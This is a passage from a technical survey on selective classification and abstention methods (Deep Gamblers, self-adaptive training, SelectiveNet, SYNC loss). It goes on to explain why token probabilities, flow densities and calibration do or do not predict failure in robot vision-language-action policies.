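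One test in Deep Gamblers suggests that the reserve can also catch unfamiliar inputs. The paper trained a small network to separate two overlapping clouds of points, centered at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then tested it on a third cloud centered at (5, −5). The reserve flagged the third cloud about as readily as the points on the border, whereas an entropy score flagged it only after rejecting most of the ordinary data. But (5, −5) is equally far from both training clouds, so it lies on an extension of the border, where any good classifier should be unsure. A cloud at (10, 10) would have been a harder test because it is far from the border.

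### Self-adaptive training

Deep Gamblers uses the same payoff for every image throughout training. Pugnana and colleagues criticize this because nothing in the loss explicitly encourages the network to abstain on harder images. *Self-Adaptive Training* (Huang, Zhang and Zhang, 2020) keeps the extra class but gives each image its own target, which depends on how well the network has been classifying that image.

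The target $t$ for the labeled class starts at 1. After an initial period, each pass through the data moves it toward the network's current probability:

$$t \leftarrow \beta t + (1-\beta)\, p_y,$$

with $\beta = 0.9$ by default. The loss for the image is

$$-\big[\,t \log p_y + (1-t) \log p_{\text{abstain}}\,\big].$$

For an easy image, the target $t$ stays near 1, so the loss is nearly ordinary cross-entropy. If the network keeps giving the labeled class a probability of only 0.3, $t$ falls to 0.54 after ten passes and eventually approaches 0.3. By then, most of the loss rewards abstention.

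Huang and colleagues originally designed the moving targets for data with wrong labels. When they replaced 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, the final targets indicated the correct class for 94.6% of the images. This supports the idea that a network's predictions partway through training contain information about which examples to distrust.

### What the CIFAR-10 results compare

All five methods have published results on CIFAR-10, with the same type of network, VGG-16. These are the error rates in percent among the accepted images:

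| Method | No abstention | 95% coverage | 90% coverage | 80% coverage | 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 6.79 | 4.55 | 2.89 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 6.79 | 4.58 | 2.92 | 1.08 | 0.43 |
| SelectiveNet | 6.79 | 4.16 | 2.43 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12 | 3.49 | 2.19 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Self-adaptive training | 6.05 | 3.37 | 1.93 | 0.67 | 0.34 |

At 90% coverage, a gate accepts 9,000 of the 10,000 test images. Softmax response lets through about 260 errors, SelectiveNet 219, Deep Gamblers 197 and self-adaptive training 174. These falling error counts look like steady progress in learning when to abstain.

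However, the first column shows that the networks' error rates differed before any of them abstained. Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training had error rates of about 6.1%, compared with 6.79% for the ordinary network, so their gates had fewer mistakes to catch. We can roughly correct for this at 95% coverage with the oracle that Rabanser and Papernot use, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. Even this perfect gate would leave an error rate of 1.9% with the ordinary network and 1.2% with the Deep Gamblers network. Softmax response has an error rate 2.7 percentage points above its oracle's, while SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training are each 2.3 points above theirs, so the two newer methods no longer lead SelectiveNet.

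At 90% coverage this correction has no effect, because a perfect gate could reject every mistake that any of these networks makes. A cruder check divides each network's error rate by its rate without abstention. Softmax response leaves 43% of the original rate, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers both leave 36%, and self-adaptive training leaves 32%. By that measure all three trained methods beat softmax response, but Deep Gamblers doesn't beat SelectiveNet.

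Even these corrected figures are uncertain. The 6.79% in SelectiveNet's row seems to belong to the ordinary network, since Geifman and El-Yaniv trained SelectiveNet only for coverage targets from 70% to 95%. If SelectiveNet's own error rate without abstention was lower, its gate reduced the error by less than the division implies. The amount of tuning also differed. Liu and colleagues searched forty payoffs, from 2 to 9.8 in steps of 0.2, but copied the results for the other methods from the SelectiveNet paper. Very few errors remain below 80% coverage, and the difference between 0.32% and 0.43% at 70% coverage is about eight images.

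### Does the learned gate earn the gain?

To test whether the improvement comes from the gate or the training, one can keep the trained network, discard its gate, and use softmax response to choose which images to accept. If this works just as well, the improvement must have come from the training. Liu and colleagues tried this informally on handwritten digits, using a network trained with the gambler's loss. Softmax response rejected almost exactly the same images as the reserve did, and they took this as a sign that better features explained their results.

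In 2022 Leo Feng and colleagues proposed this as a general method, training with SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers or self-adaptive training and then selecting by softmax response. They also suspected that an extra class makes a network more likely to overfit the easier examples, so they added a term based on the entropy of the predictions.

The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues provides a partial check by testing SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training both with their own gates and with softmax response. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the leading methods in at least one comparison when it used its own gate, but never when it used softmax response. Self-adaptive training was never significantly worse with either. Adding the entropy term did not help SelectiveNet, which was then significantly worse at least once with each gate.

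So the benchmark results support Feng and colleagues' conclusion about SelectiveNet, but they give no reason to replace the gate in self-adaptive training. They also weaken the case for special training, because softmax response on an ordinary network was among the two best methods for both two-class and many-class problems. A method that is never significantly worse may still be slightly worse, but a developer who chose the ordinary network would have lost little.

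Deep Gamblers did badly on the two-class datasets. Its error, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the most common class, was 0.615 at 99% coverage and 0.564 at 70%. It was worse than softmax response at 99% coverage and also improved less by abstaining. With two classes, the payoff must be between 1 and 2, which may leave little room for a setting that works. Pugnana and colleagues did not test the Deep Gamblers network with softmax response as its gate, so the benchmark can't show how much of the poor performance was due to the network and how much to the gate.

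SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, when used with their own gates, also reduced rare classes' share of the accepted cases more than the other methods in the benchmark. At 70% coverage, a rare class's share fell to 38% of its normal level with SelectiveNet and 41% with Deep Gamblers.

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, offer a convincing explanation for SelectiveNet's weakness. Its gate learns from the loss on training images, and a modern network can label nearly all of them correctly. Once almost every training loss is close to zero, the difference $\ell_i - \hat r$ that moves the gate is too. The training loss then doesn't distinguish image types that will cause errors on new data from easy ones.

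Their remedy is to train the gate to imitate softmax response. SYNC loss adds this term to SelectiveNet's loss:

$$\mu \left( g(x) - \big(\max_j p_j(x)\big)^{\gamma} \right)^2,$$

where $\mu$ sets the weight of the term and $\gamma$ bends the scale of the target. They compared the result with SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-100, on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and on photographs of car models. These are the error rates in percent at 50% coverage:

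| Dataset | Training method | Own gate | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SelectiveNet | 10.38 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep Gamblers | 13.54 | 4.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | SYNC loss | 3.96 | 3.52 |
| ImageNet-100 | SelectiveNet | 5.51 | 4.51 |
| ImageNet-100 | Deep Gamblers | 18.85 | 6.17 |
| ImageNet-100 | SYNC loss | 3.25 | 5.60 |
| Stanford Cars | SelectiveNet | 15.53 | 15.43 |
| Stanford Cars | Deep Gamblers | 21.76 | 14.42 |
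| Stanford Cars | SYNC loss | 15.26 | 15.17 |

For both SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, softmax response did better than the method's own rejection score in every case, though SelectiveNet's two scores were practically level on the car photographs. On ImageNet-100, the Deep Gamblers network had an error rate of 20.8% with no abstention. Rejecting half the images by the reserve, the output for the extra class, reduced the error only to 18.9%, so the reserve barely ranked them. Softmax response on the same network reduced it to 6.2%, so the network evidently contained the information needed to rank the images, but the reserve did not reflect it.

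SYNC loss fixed most of this. On CIFAR-100, its gate nearly matched softmax response, but only with a well-chosen $\gamma$. At 60% coverage, the gate's error rate ranged from about 6% to 13% across the three values of $\gamma$ tested, and the highest rate was worse than the original SelectiveNet gate's. Softmax response had error rates between 5.4% and 6.5% on the same networks.

The ImageNet-100 result is the best evidence so far in favor of a learned gate. The SYNC gate's 3.25% error is lower than that of every softmax response in the table, including the 4.51% from the plain SelectiveNet network, and the gate did better than that network's softmax response at every coverage from 30% to 90%. This is odd, because a gate that copied its target perfectly would rank images exactly as softmax response does, whatever the value of $\gamma$. The gate must have benefited from departing from its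 target. Mishra and colleagues suggest that ImageNet gives better calibrated softmax outputs during training, but that doesn't explain why the gate did better than the softmax response of its own network.

Their comparison also includes an ordinary network's error only without abstention, so we can't tell whether plain softmax response would have done as well as the specially trained networks. Softmax response did well in the 2024 benchmark, so the sensible default for a classifier is still to train normally and use it to decide when to abstain. A learned gate is worth trying if there are enough held-out data to check that it does better.

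### When there is no softmax response

That advice assumes that the model outputs class probabilities. A regression model outputs a number instead, so it has no ready-made confidence score to use in place of a learned gate. SelectiveNet needs only small changes to handle regression. The prediction and auxiliary heads output a number and use squared error as their loss, while the selection head and the coverage penalty stay the same.

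Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this version on a dataset of 1,030 concrete samples, predicting each one's strength from its ingredients and age. They compared it with Monte Carlo dropout, using the variance over 200 passes as the uncertainty score:

| Coverage | SelectiveNet, mean squared error | Dropout, mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.45 | 39.01 |
| 80% | 30.48 | 35.53 |
| 70% | 27.94 | 33.70 |
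| 50% | 26.81 | 28.90 |

At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's error was 14% lower, and it needed one pass instead of 200. However, abstention reduced error much less than it does with images. Rejecting 30% of the samples reduced the squared error by 27%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it reduced the error rate by 95%.

The test used only one small dataset, which is weak evidence for a general method, and it did not include an ensemble. Deep Gamblers is not an alternative for regression, because its horse-race formulation needs a fixed list of outcomes, and Liu and colleagues left regression to future work. SelectiveNet's gate still learns from training losses in regression, so if the network fits its training data too closely, the gate could have as little to learn from as it did on CIFAR-100. SYNC loss can't fix this, because it needs class probabilities to compute the gate's training target.

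## Why does a generated robot action have no single class probability?

SelectiveNet can handle regression because each prediction is one number with one right answer. A robot policy generates a whole movement, and neither tokenized policies nor diffusion and flow policies output the probability that the movement will work.

### How a movement becomes tokens

The simplest tokenizers divide each component of an action into bins. The policy in *OpenVLA* (2024) outputs seven components per time step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. For each component, *OpenVLA* divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, so that a few extreme movements don't widen them. It replaces the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with these bins, then trains the model to predict the next token with cross-entropy,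 as for a classifier. Predicting each token is therefore a classification, with its own softmax response.

Binning produces very long sequences when a robot plans many steps ahead. One second of two-armed shirt folding, with 14 components and 50 time steps, takes 700 tokens. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, also explain why these tokens teach a network little: in a smooth movement, each value is nearly a copy of the one before. Their tokenizer, FAST, compresses the chunk first:

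1. It rescales each component so that nearly all its values lie between −1 and 1.
2. It rewrites each component's path as a sum of cosine waves. Low frequencies describe the overall shape and high frequencies describe abrupt changes.
3. It multiplies the size of each wave by a constant and rounds to an integer, which turns most of them into zeros.
4. It puts the integers in a row, lowest frequencies first, and merges common runs into single tokens, as language models do with common runs of letters.

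FAST encodes one second of shirt folding in 53 tokens on average. But a token can combine parts of several frequency components, each of which spans the whole action chunk, so a low token probability doesn't show which joint or moment is uncertain.

Some token sequences don't encode a movement. FAST tokens must decode into exactly the right number of integers. *ActionCodec2* (2026) explains that with one token too many or too few, decoding fails and the robot stays still for that chunk. A formatting error causes this pause, even though it looks like abstention.

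### Multiplying the token probabilities

A policy that generates tokens one at a time conditions each on those before it. The probability of the sequence $w_1, \dots, w_n$, given the observation $o$, is the product

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid o, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

If every token has a probability of 0.9, a single action of seven tokens has a probability of $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. A chunk of eight such actions has 56 tokens and a probability of about 0.003. The policy's confidence in each token is the same in both cases, but the action would pass a threshold of 0.4 and the chunk would not.

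The product of the token probabilities shrinks with each added token. If every chunk has the same number of tokens, this doesn't affect the ranking, and a threshold set on held-out cases accounts for it. But FAST chunks vary in length. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, *BiCAT* (2026) reports 9 to 80 FAST tokens per chunk, with an average of 26.8. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the shortest chunk has a probability of 0.39 and the longest 0.0002. Abrupt movements usually need more tokens, so a gate based on the product would tend to reject them even when they were likely to succeed. Averaging the log probabilities removes this effect of length, but many high-probability tokens can then mask a low-probability one.

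The product of the token probabilities also depends on the tokenizer. *TOAST* (Shirai, Motoda and colleagues, 2026) compares tokenizers on chunks of ten seven-component actions. Binning uses 70 tokens per chunk, a method that fits smooth curves uses 35, and a learned tokenizer uses 8. If each token had a probability of 0.9, the product for the same movement would be 0.0006, 0.03 or 0.43, respectively.

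Different FAST sequences can decode to exactly the same movement, because a merged token can be replaced by the smaller tokens it combines. One training method uses these alternatives, sampling from up to 64 for each chunk. If a policy learned to use 64 sequences equally often, each would have a probability of about 0.016, even if the policy always produced the same movement. The movement's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that encode it.

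For some tokenized policies, even the product of token probabilities is ambiguous. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) divides actions into bins but fills in the tokens of a chunk in parallel instead of from left to right. Each token's probability depends on which others the model has already filled in, so the same finished chunk can have different products depending on the order of filling.

### Neighboring bins are not rival classes

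When a policy splits its probability between action bins 120 and 121, the uncertainty usually isn't a problem. *SURE* (Zhang, Choo and colleagues, 2026) points out that adjacent bins stand for nearby motions, and several nearby motions may all succeed. Softmax response ignores this closeness, so it treats the split like a classifier's split between "cat" and "truck", where the uncertainty is a real problem.

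Suppose that one component covers a range of 50 mm, so each of the 256 bins is about 0.2 mm wide:

| Where the policy puts its probability | Softmax response | Entropy | Standard deviation of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third on each of three adjacent bins | 0.33 | 1.10 nats | 0.16 mm |
| One third each on the lowest, middle and highest bins | 0.33 | 1.10 nats | 20 mm |

In the first row, the arm goes to practically the same place whichever bin the policy picks, while in the second it could go to three quite different places. Softmax response and entropy are identical in the two rows, but the standard deviation differs because it depends on the positions of the bins. Multiplying the probabilities across components makes the problem worse. If each of the six position and rotation components is split evenly over three adjacent bins, there are 729 combinations with a probability of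 0.0014 each, and they are all nearly the same movement.

Some of a policy's apparent uncertainty can also come from where the tokenizer places its bin boundaries. A slight variation in a movement can change its token near a boundary, but not in the middle of a bin. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) proves that an upper bound on token entropy rises as actions get closer to the boundaries.

Zhang and colleagues designed their policy to account for how close bins are to each other. Its decoder shares evidence between neighboring bins and outputs the probability-weighted average of the bin centers. This works well for adjacent bins, but averaging a path to the left of a cup with a path to the right produces a path that runs into the cup.

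### How noise becomes a movement

Diffusion and flow policies work with continuous values, so they need no bins. Flow matching is now the dominant approach for VLAs, according to Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026), in *When One Step Is Enough*. A chunk of $H$ actions with $d$ components each is a list of $D = H \times d$ numbers. In training, the algorithm takes a demonstrated chunk $x_1$, draws a list $x_0$ of the same length from a standard normal distribution, and picks a random point on the straight line between them:

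$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1.$$

The network $v_\theta$ sees this point, the time $t$ and the observation, and learns to predict the direction of the line by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0) \big\|^2.$$

Lines from many pairs of noise and demonstration can cross at the same point, so the network can at best predict their average direction.

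To generate a movement, the policy draws fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity for $N$ equal steps:

$$x_{t + 1/N} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{N}\, v_\theta(x_t, t, o).$$

The models Sujit and colleagues tested normally use 4 to 10 steps. A diffusion policy removes noise in a similar loop, and many versions add a little fresh noise at each step.

A flow policy turns random starting noise and an observation into a movement, without a softmax that would assign probabilities to a set of classes. All the randomness comes from the starting noise, so the same noise and observation always give the same movement, but different noise may send the arm around the other side of a cup.

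### A density is not a probability

The sampling loop still defines a distribution over movements, because it transforms normally distributed noise into action chunks. But the action values are continuous, so any exact movement has a probability of zero. It has a density instead, which is probability per unit of volume.

Suppose a policy's choice of gripper position follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm in each of three directions. The probability density at the center is about 63,000 per cubic meter, or 0.000063 per cubic millimeter. A threshold of 0.5 on the density would therefore accept the central position if lengths are in meters but reject it if they are in millimeters.

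Entropy has the same problem once the values are continuous. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the standard formula for a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \ln\!\big[(2\pi e)^d \det \Sigma\big].$$

For the gripper, this entropy is −9.6 nats in meters and 11.2 nats in millimeters, whereas the entropy of a distribution over classes is never negative.

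For a single policy, changing units multiplies every density by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. An engineer could therefore keep one set of units and choose a threshold from held-out cases. This threshold fails when action chunks have different lengths or when it comes from a different robot. It also fails if the engineer converts joint angles into gripper positions, because the conversion factor then depends on the arm's pose, and the ranking can change as well.

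A policy can give a high density to an action even if it rarely chooses that kind of movement. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how often a policy samples a mode, a group of similar actions, from the score of one action within it. Suppose a policy moves past a cup on the left 90% of the time, anywhere in a 10 cm range, and on the right 10% of the time, always within the same half centimeter. If it uses each range evenly, the density is 0.09 per centimeter on the left and 0.2 per centimeter on the right, so the rarer route has the higher density.

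Integrating the density over a region gives a probability, such as the chance that the gripper lands within 1 cm of a handle. But choosing the region requires deciding which movements count as equivalent, and that depends on the task.

### What it costs to compute the density

Where a flow squeezes nearby points together, the density rises, and where it spreads them apart, the density falls. The divergence of the velocity field measures this spreading. It is the trace of the matrix of derivatives $\partial v_\theta / \partial x_t$, the sum of the entries on its diagonal. Grathwohl, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *FFJORD*, compute the density of a generated output by adding up the divergence along its path:

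$$\log p(x_1 \mid o) = \log p(x_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right) dt.$$

For example, suppose an ideal flow turns a standard normal distribution over one number into a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. It squeezes the points tenfold, so the integral is $\ln 0.1 \approx -2.3$ and the density at the center rises from 0.4 to 4.

Computing the trace exactly takes about as long as $D$ evaluations of the network, because each diagonal entry needs a separate derivative. A chunk of 50 seven-component actions contains 350 numbers, so ten steps would take the equivalent of about 3,500 evaluations, on top of the ten that generate the movement. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, say this takes too much computation to be practical in high dimensions. For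 a tokenized policy, *CrossVLA* (2026) notes that the log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, which the policy already computes when it generates the action.

Grathwohl and colleagues avoid most of the cost with a random estimate. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives and $\epsilon$ is a random vector with mean zero and unit covariance, then

$$\mathrm{Tr}(J) = \mathbb{E}\big[\epsilon^\top J\, \epsilon\big].$$

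Using one random vector per step takes about as much compute as one more evaluation, so ten steps need roughly ten extra evaluations instead of 3,500. The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be inaccurate. Zhao and colleagues use it to compare sampled action chunks during training. Compute alone therefore doesn't rule out density as a score for flow policies. According to *FLAG* (2026), exact densities are typically unavailable for diffusion models.

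The density also depends on the number of sampling steps. Sujit and colleagues found that the larger VLAs they tested succeed about as often with one step as with their usual number, although the movements vary less. In the example above, the ideal velocity at the start leads from every $x_0$ straight to the mean, so a one-step sampler would always output 2 and have no finite density. With many small steps, the same network gives a density of 4 at that point.

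### An action is not right or wrong by itself

Even an exact probability for the movement may differ from the probability that the task succeeds. An image label is right or wrong as soon as the classifier outputs it, but whether an action was right depends on how the rollout ends. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step task in which the first action determines success and the second has no effect. A perfect policy always takes the correct first action, then chooses between two second actions at random. Its probability for the second action is 0.5, although success is certain.

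Something similar can happen on a real robot when an arm moves with nothing in its grip, because it doesn't matter then whether the gripper is open or closed. If the people who gave the demonstrations opened and closed it at random, the policy will be very unsure about the gripper but no more likely to fail. Conversely, a policy can fail while giving a high probability to every step, as when it reaches for a bottle that is no longer there.

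Several actions may also be right at once, such as the two ways around the cup, though such distinct alternatives may be less common than this example suggests. Sujit and colleagues cite earlier work that found them largely absent from robot datasets, probably because the observations are so detailed that few demonstrations share the same one. Small differences in pose and timing are still enough to spread probability over many successful movements.

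The final label is also crude. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked experts to grade 908 successful rollouts. In some, the robot had bumped into objects or dropped them repeatedly, and in a few it seemed to have succeeded by luck.

### What each classical score needs

Softmax response needs discrete outcomes, each with a probability. Continuous actions don't meet this requirement. Single action tokens do, but they are the wrong outcomes to use because each represents a bin of action values, not a distinct movement or a successful task.

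Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout need comparable outputs. Two copies of the same flow policy can go around a cup on different sides because they started from different noise. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, therefore give every variant of a policy the same starting noise, so that any remaining difference comes from the weights. FAST sequences of different lengths don't line up token by token, but their decoded movements are comparable. Monte Carlo dropout also requires a network trained with dropout, which rules out many pretrained VLAs.

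SelectiveNet needs a loss that measures how badly the model did on each example. Imitation learning supplies a loss, but it measures distance from one demonstration. If the demonstrator closed the gripper at step 6 and the policy closes it at step 8, the loss counts two steps as wrong, even if both grasps work. The flow-matching loss also depends on the random noise and time drawn for each example, so a gate trained on it would partly fit that randomness.

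The gambler's loss requires a finite list of outcomes, so it doesn't suit regression. A single action token with 256 bins provides such a list, but the abstention probability would then measure uncertainty about the bin. For a continuous action, the loss $-\log(p_y + p_{\text{abstain}}/o)$ would add a probability density to a probability. If the action is a 3D position, changing meters to millimeters would shrink the density $p_y$ a billionfold and leave $p_{\text{abstain}}/o$ unchanged. A bet on whether the rollout succeeds has only two outcomes and works in any units, but training a model to make that bet requires labeled rollouts, including failures.

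## What do token probabilities reveal about a tokenized policy?

A tokenized policy computes a probability for every token it generates, which provides a confidence score without a second network or labeled rollouts. This score is the closest a robot policy comes to softmax response. On long tasks, however, simple summaries of these probabilities have separated failures from successes only about as well as chance. Better ways of combining the probabilities recover a useful signal, and one 2026 training method relies on confident rollouts succeeding more often.

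### From one token to a whole rollout

Let $p_k$ be the probability of the $k$-th possible token, and let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the two largest probabilities. The table shows four common uncertainty scores for two distributions, A and B. In A, three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In B, one token has a probability of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each.

| Score | Formula | A | B |
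|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log probability of the likeliest token | $-\ln p_{(1)}$ | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Top-two margin | $1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)})$ | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| DeepGini | $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$ | 0.90 | 1.23 |

A and B have the same log probability. A is more uncertain by margin because its second most likely token has a higher probability, while B is more uncertain by DeepGini and entropy because its remaining probability is more spread out. DeepGini, which Valle and colleagues adapted from neural-network testing, is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give different tokens.

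A gate needs one number, but OpenVLA produces seven tokens per time step, so a 300-step rollout yields 2,100 scores. The usual approach is to average the token scores or take the worst one at each step, then average those values or take the worst across the rollout.

### Near chance on long tasks

*SAFE* includes four such scores as baselines for its learned detector. The test used LIBERO's Long suite, also known as LIBERO-10, and these are the AUROCs:

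| Score | OpenVLA, seen tasks | OpenVLA, unseen tasks | pi0-FAST, seen tasks | pi0-FAST, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest negative log probability | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Average negative log probability | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Largest entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Average entropy | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The split between seen and unseen tasks matters for a detector trained on the seen ones. Token scores need no training, so the gap between their seen and unseen columns reflects only which rollouts ended up in each. That gap reaches 0.16 for the largest-entropy score on pi0-FAST, so small differences in this table mean little.

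The OpenVLA results are all near 0.5, and later tests gave similar results. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues averaged over 21 random splits of the tasks instead of three, and simple token scores for OpenVLA had AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.56. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) scored each step by the least confident of its seven tokens and got an AUROC of 0.45. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the policy was, if anything, slightly more confident in failed attempts.

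The tokenizer may help explain why pi0-FAST did better, since a FAST token spans the whole action chunk and its probability may reflect more of the plan. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because UniVLA, another policy with frequency-based tokens, had AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.57 in tests by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues. The AUROC for pi0-FAST also fell to about 0.5 when they scored it on a real Franka arm.

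### Better results from other tests

Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, got much higher numbers from the same kinds of score. They collected 600 rollouts per policy on LIBERO's Object suite:

| Score | OpenVLA-OFT | pi0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top token probability | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Top-two margin | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepGini | 0.77 | 0.64 |

OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, failed only 26 times, so its AUROC of 0.83 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1. With a threshold, the top-probability score classified 92.6% of its rollouts correctly, which is lower than the 95.7% that a monitor would have achieved by never raising an alarm.

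The OpenVLA-OFT in this test has a continuous action head, and pi0 uses flow matching, so neither outputs its final action as tokens. For such policies, Valle and colleagues compute the scores on a discrete representation from an earlier stage of the model. Lyu and colleagues adopted their metrics. Scores computed this way can miss any uncertainty that arises later, when the model generates the movement.

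Valle and colleagues tested whether confidence tracks the quality of a movement. Experts graded 908 successful rollouts, and several of the study's eight uncertainty metrics and five quality metrics correlated moderately to strongly with the grades. Yet pi0's confidence was generally high, although it often performed its successful tasks poorly. A correlation among successes doesn't mean that a score can predict failure, but some of the metrics separated failed attempts from successful ones of a given quality.

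An earlier version of SentryVLA, called *ReconVLA*, applied conformal prediction directly to the action tokens. The revised method predicts how far a sampled action chunk is from what a human demonstrator did in the same situation. A small network $f$ estimates the 90th percentile of this distance $d$. Held-out demonstrations then supply a correction $q$ such that

$$\Pr\big(d \leq f(x) + q\big) \geq 0.9,$$

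provided that new cases resemble the held-out ones. The correction is the same for every candidate action, so it calibrates the bound without changing the ranking. With pi0, executing the best-ranked of ten candidates raised the success rate from 56% to 73%, while averaging the ten gave 66%. The guarantee itself is narrower than it may sound. It covers one randomly sampled candidate, not the one that the method selects, and it bounds the distance from a demonstration rather than the chance of failure.

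### Is the confidence calibrated?

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) measures the calibration of OpenVLA on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, at full precision and in two compressed versions, with 500 attempts for each of the nine combinations of suite and version. The confidence score is the average top probability over the seven action tokens, measured before the robot moves.

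They used two main measures, expected calibration error and the Brier score, and lower is better for both. To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted the attempts by confidence into 12 equal groups and averaged the gap between confidence and success rate. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0.

Zollo and Zemel also tried a prompt ensemble. A language model writes 20 paraphrases of the instruction, such as "lift the black bowl" for "pick up the black bowl", and the policy's confidence is averaged over them. Here are the results at full precision. The last column, which is not from their paper, is the Brier score of a forecaster who always reports the suite's overall success rate:

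| Suite | Success rate | Calibration error, original prompt | Calibration error, 20 paraphrases | Brier score, original prompt | Brier score, 20 paraphrases | Brier score, constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.052 | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.142 |
| Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.106 |
| Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.197 | 0.183 |

The paraphrases improved every measure for every model and suite, and cut the calibration error by more than 20% on average. But the constant forecast, which is useless for abstention, has a better Brier score than the original confidence on all three suites and a better one than the prompt ensemble on two. The first camera image may contain too little information about how the attempt will go.

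Zollo and Zemel also found that calibration error was lower where the policy succeeded more often, and concluded that better policies tend to be better calibrated. But the same pattern would also appear if confidence barely varied and was too high, because a higher success rate would then be closer to the reported confidence. A policy that always reported 92% confidence would have calibration errors of 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16 on these suites, close to the measured values.

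Confidence became more informative once the robot had started. Calibration error fell until about halfway through the rollout and then leveled off or rose again, and the gap in confidence between successes and failures was also widest around then. Averaging confidence over all steps so far separated failures from successes fairly well, but the confidence values were still too high. Zollo and Zemel suggest letting the robot carry out a safe opening movement before checking its confidence. However, no one can tell when a rollout is halfway through while it is still running. LIBERO ends a successful rollout as soon as the task is done and lets a failed one run to the time limit, so the halfway point comes later in a failure.

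Their last remedy is a version of Platt scaling, which passes a confidence score through a fitted S-shaped curve. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of five between the components of a movement, so they fitted a separate curve to each:

$$\tilde c = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{d=1}^{7} \sigma(\alpha_d\, m_d + \beta_d), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $m_d$ is the top probability for component $d$. This reduced calibration error by more than 20% in some cases compared with a single curve. Unlike a single rising curve, separate curves can also reorder the attempts, because they give some components more influence than others.

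### Why averages hide failures

A missed grasp may take a second or two of a much longer rollout. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that averaging entropy over the whole rollout hides the brief rise that accompanies such a mistake. Taking the maximum instead can make successful rollouts look uncertain, because they also contain short, harmless spikes. In the paper's tests, the plain maximum did worse than the average.

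Their alternative is to average entropy within a sliding window and take the highest window. If $e_k$ is the average token entropy at step $k$ and the window has $w$ steps, the score is

$$S = \max_t\; \frac{1}{w} \sum_{k=t}^{t+w-1} e_k.$$

Suppose two rollouts each last 300 steps. In the failed rollout, entropy is 2.0 for 30 consecutive steps and 0.5 for the rest. In the successful one, it is 4.0 for a single step and 0.7 for the rest.

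| Pooling | Failed rollout | Successful rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Maximum | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest 30-step window | 2.0 | 0.81 |

Only the window gives the failed rollout the higher uncertainty.

Tang and colleagues added two kinds of weighting. The first changes the weight of a component's entropy when the component reverses direction between steps, since a shaking arm may be in trouble. The second gives each of the seven components its own weight, which an automatic search tunes on half of the rollouts, along with the other settings. These are the AUROCs for OpenVLA on the other half:

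| Score | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Highest window | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Window and reversal weighting | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
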